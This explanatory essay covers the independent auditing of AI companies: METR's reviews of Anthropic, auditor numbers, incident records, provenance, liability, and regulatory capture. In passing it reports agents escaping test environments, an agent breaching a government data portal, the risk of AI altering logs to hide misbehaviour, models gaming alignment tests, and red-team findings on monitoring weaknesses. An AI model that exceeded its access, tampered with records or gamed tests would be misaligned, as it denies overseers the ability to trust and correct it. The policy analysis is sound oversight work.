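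METR tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers, which is a plausible reason. METR kept the right to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. So readers know how much is missing,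 but they have to trust METR's reading of it. If a second auditor with the same access worked separately and reached similar estimates, outsiders would have better grounds for believing them, as sailors did when two human computers had calculated the same table. Both auditors would still depend on the records Anthropic showed them.

Another METR review was much lighter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. A reader told only that "METR reviewed the report" could not distinguish this review from one that involved eleven weeks inside the company.

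Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it has begun giving METR staff access like that of its own employees and is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It listed expertise and independence as requirements for evaluators and said they should hold no equity in the company.

Auditors with that much access become worth attacking. METR (2026) reported that thieves stole one of its access keys in March and used a large amount of computing credit, and that attackers probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An auditor for six rival companies would hold secrets from all of them and need security to match.

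In Europe, regulators can audit AI models without an invitation. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had left their test environments. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission's powers may not apply during testing, when these incidents happened.

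### Are there enough auditors?

METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks for one question. At that rate, examining one question a year at each of the accord's six companies would take roughly 3.5 auditors, each working 46 weeks a year.

| Level of auditing | Person-weeks a year | Full-time auditors |
|---|---|---|
| One question per company, once a year | 165 | 4 |
| Four subjects per company, twice a year | 1,320 | 29 |
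| A permanent team on each of four subjects at each company | 2,760 | 60 |

The four subjects might be control of AI agents, hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and the speed of AI research. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website, and they also do research. If they spent a third of their time on audits, METR could do twice the work in the first row but less than a third of the work in the second. Government institutes and firms such as SecureBio and Accenture add capacity, but a biologist cannot easily replace someone who knows how to test a monitoring system. If 20 companies needed auditing instead of six, the second row would rise to about 96 people.

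Narrow checks need far fewer people. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses. Doing that four times a year at all six companies would take fewer than two full-time people.

There are therefore probably enough auditors for a first round, but not for continuous auditing on several subjects. Finding auditors is harder than paying them, at least for METR, because people who understand how tests of leading models go wrong can also work for the companies that build them. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which would pay 29 auditors for nearly five years at an assumed $500,000 a year each. It became independent in 2023 and took about three years to reach its present size.

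The speed of audits also matters. An auditor who starts on 31 December and works at METR's pace finishes eleven weeks later, in mid-March. If models keep improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, as METR's main measurement implies, they improve about as much in those eleven weeks as they used to in 21. By then, the company may have replaced the model that was audited.

### Records that nobody can make afterwards

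Incident reporting doesn't meet the first condition, because a government could open an office for it within months. It easily meets the second, because information about incidents that nobody wrote down is lost, and a useful record takes years to build up.

Sharing reports helps companies recognize rare failures sooner. If each of six companies sees a certain failure once every two years, each waits about two years for its first example and may dismiss it as a one-off. If they share reports, each learns of about three a year.

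Companies now disclose incidents mostly when they choose to. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have described tests in which models reached outside systems. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age. In November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

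Even a prompt incident report depends on accurate logs. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record the systems' actions as carefully as the most sensitive security systems. Developers can't reconstruct a log that an agent has altered, so they have to protect it before an incident happens.

Proof of origin also has to be set up early. One method is the digital signature, which somebody has to add while the file's origin is still known. The maker of a file uses a secret key to produce a short code from its contents, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this maker signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. A signature doesn't show that a person wrote the text or that it is true, just as an entry in the Stationers' register established who owned a book but nothing about its contents.

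Labels can also mislead. Naito cites experiments in which people rated the same statement as less accurate when it was labeled as written by AI, whether or not the statement was true. And a rule requiring authors to disclose AI use mostly affects honest ones. As of December 2026, there is no general system, only separate arrangements such as journals' disclosure rules and Ghostty's vouching. For projects with few reviewers, knowing who takes responsibility for a change is probably more useful than knowing how much of it AI wrote.

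A company can easily recall a model that runs on its own computers, as xAI did with Grok, provided that it has kept the previous version. Keeping an older version ready costs little, so companies can arrange this now. None of the dated commitments under the White House accord covers withdrawing a released model. No one can recall downloaded copies, not even the Commission, whose power to restrict a model's access to the market doesn't extend to them. Models that anyone may download therefore have to be checked before release.

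### Specifications, standards and liability

Programmers can usually write a machine-checkable specification after the program exists, as they did for the zlib compression library. Shared definitions take longer to develop. Lean's volunteers could certify Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release because experts had already vetted the library definitions behind it. Definitions for banking rules or medical doses would need similar vetting, and few companies will pay for definitions that their competitors can use for free.

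Ma's blueprints, which link each claim in a paper to its evidence, would do something similar for research, though without a proof. He took the idea from a tool that mathematicians use to divide a long proof among many people. Suppose an author needs ten hours to prepare a blueprint and it saves each careful reader two hours. With more than five such readers it saves time overall, but the author gets none of that time back, so journals or funders would have to require blueprints. Checkers could then examine whether the evidence supports the claims, but would still need their own knowledge of the field to judge whether the result was new or important.

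Reference standards let people compare one check with another. Without them, METR could not explain the difference between two of its estimates. Using Anthropic's own version of a combined benchmark, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models. A common record of test conditions might have shown which, but testers would have had to keep it from the beginning.

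A few standards exist, including two that METR's staff helped to write (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025). AEF-1 covers the independence, access and openness of outside evaluations, and STREAM covers what companies should publish about their tests, so far mainly those related to chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 addresses much of what Desai found missing from the accord, and the signatories could adopt it before their auditors begin.

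Legal liability gives firms a reason to pay for the other checks. In the earlier example of an unchecked update, the firm bore $500 of the $3,000 average damage and saved money by skipping an $800 check. Suppose its victims could recover the other $2,500 with probability *q*. Skipping the check would then cost the firm an average of 500 + 2,500*q* dollars, which is more than $800 once *q* passes 0.12, or about one case in eight. But victims cannot win if nobody can establish which system did the harm, so liability depends on incident records and proof of origin. It also fails when the damage is more than the firm owns.

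Insurers could spread that risk, and Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sell AI services together with a promise to cover their failures. To price the promise, an insurer needs data. After 1,000 uses without a failure, it can be about 95 percent sure only that the failure rate is below roughly three in 1,000. If one failure costs $1 million, a fair premium could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $3,000 per use.

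American law on this is unsettled. A machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a proposal to override state AI laws without creating new regulators. Congress had not enacted it when AGORA collected the text in July. Courts can still use ordinary law on negligence and defective products, but they will need years of cases to work out how it applies to AI agents.

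### The case against building early

People who oppose building these institutions early can point out that the first one governments built for print, English licensing, served censorship and a guild's monopoly and did little for accuracy. A government that can block an AI model for safety could also block one whose answers it dislikes. Large companies could welcome strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and the accord's six signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Desai wants more auditing but warns that expensive assessments would shut out smaller firms.

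Governments can avoid much of this by keeping the power to inspect models separate from the power to block their release. METR can publish a finding but can't stop a release, so it would be of little use as a censor. This also makes it a weaker check, because a company may ignore the finding. Blocking a release is easiest to justify for a downloadable model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since nobody can recall the model once it is out. A test for that ability is also so narrow that an official would find it hard to use to suppress opinions.

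Licensed private regulators are a compromise. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license them and require AI companies to buy their services. With several competing regulators, checking would not depend on a single guild like the Stationers' Company. But companies would tend to choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would need its own skilled auditors to judge the regulators by their results.

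Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the talk of auditing is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to do well on the tests. Companies also rarely make safety claims precise enough for outsiders to check. Auditors who certified a model under these conditions would be like the London physicians who promised that daily experience had confirmed a medicine made from fox lungs. An audit certificate could then do more harm than no certificate, because people would stop asking questions.

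This is a strong argument against certificates, but a much weaker one against records, access and training, which investigators will need whichever theory of the danger turns out to be right. Cotra herself considers outside evaluators valuable and wants companies to be more open about their evidence. Some checks also work without a settled theory. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. They did not need to know an AI system's goals to find them.

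Rules written early can also stay in force after conditions change. METR's website used to list finding new software vulnerabilities as something AI might one day do, but METR had to remove that example because AI systems now do it. A law that treated that ability as a distant warning sign would already be out of date. A legislature may need years to update such a law, and companies that have paid to comply with it may resist the change.

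One way to keep early rules from becoming hard to change is to give each one an expiry date. Licensing ended in England because Parliament let the Act lapse in 1695, which was easier than repealing it. But the Act had also lapsed in 1679 and was revived six years later, so an expiry date only makes people decide again. Waiting to make rules is risky too, because private customs can also become hard to change. If companies spend the next few years choosing their own auditors and redacting what they like, people may come to expect those terms.

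The hardest objection to answer is that AI companies may capture the institutions that check them. The companies decide whom to invite, what to show them and often what they may publish. METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of the leading ones, but its research uses large amounts of free computing from those companies. An accounting firm that checks a company and hopes to sell it other services has a stronger reason than METR to avoid criticizing it.

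METR's record is reassuring but limited. In May, METR (2026) argued that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but judged that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed, so the review may not have prompted the statement.

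These disagreements show that an invited auditor can criticise its host in public. But METR has its own donors, and a firm that depends on audit fees may behave differently. Paying auditors from a common fund, and having someone other than the company choose them, would remove part of the pressure to please the company. METR would still have no right to return, since Anthropic can withdraw its access. A legal right of access would change that, and the European Commission's powers come closest to one among the arrangements in force in December 2026.
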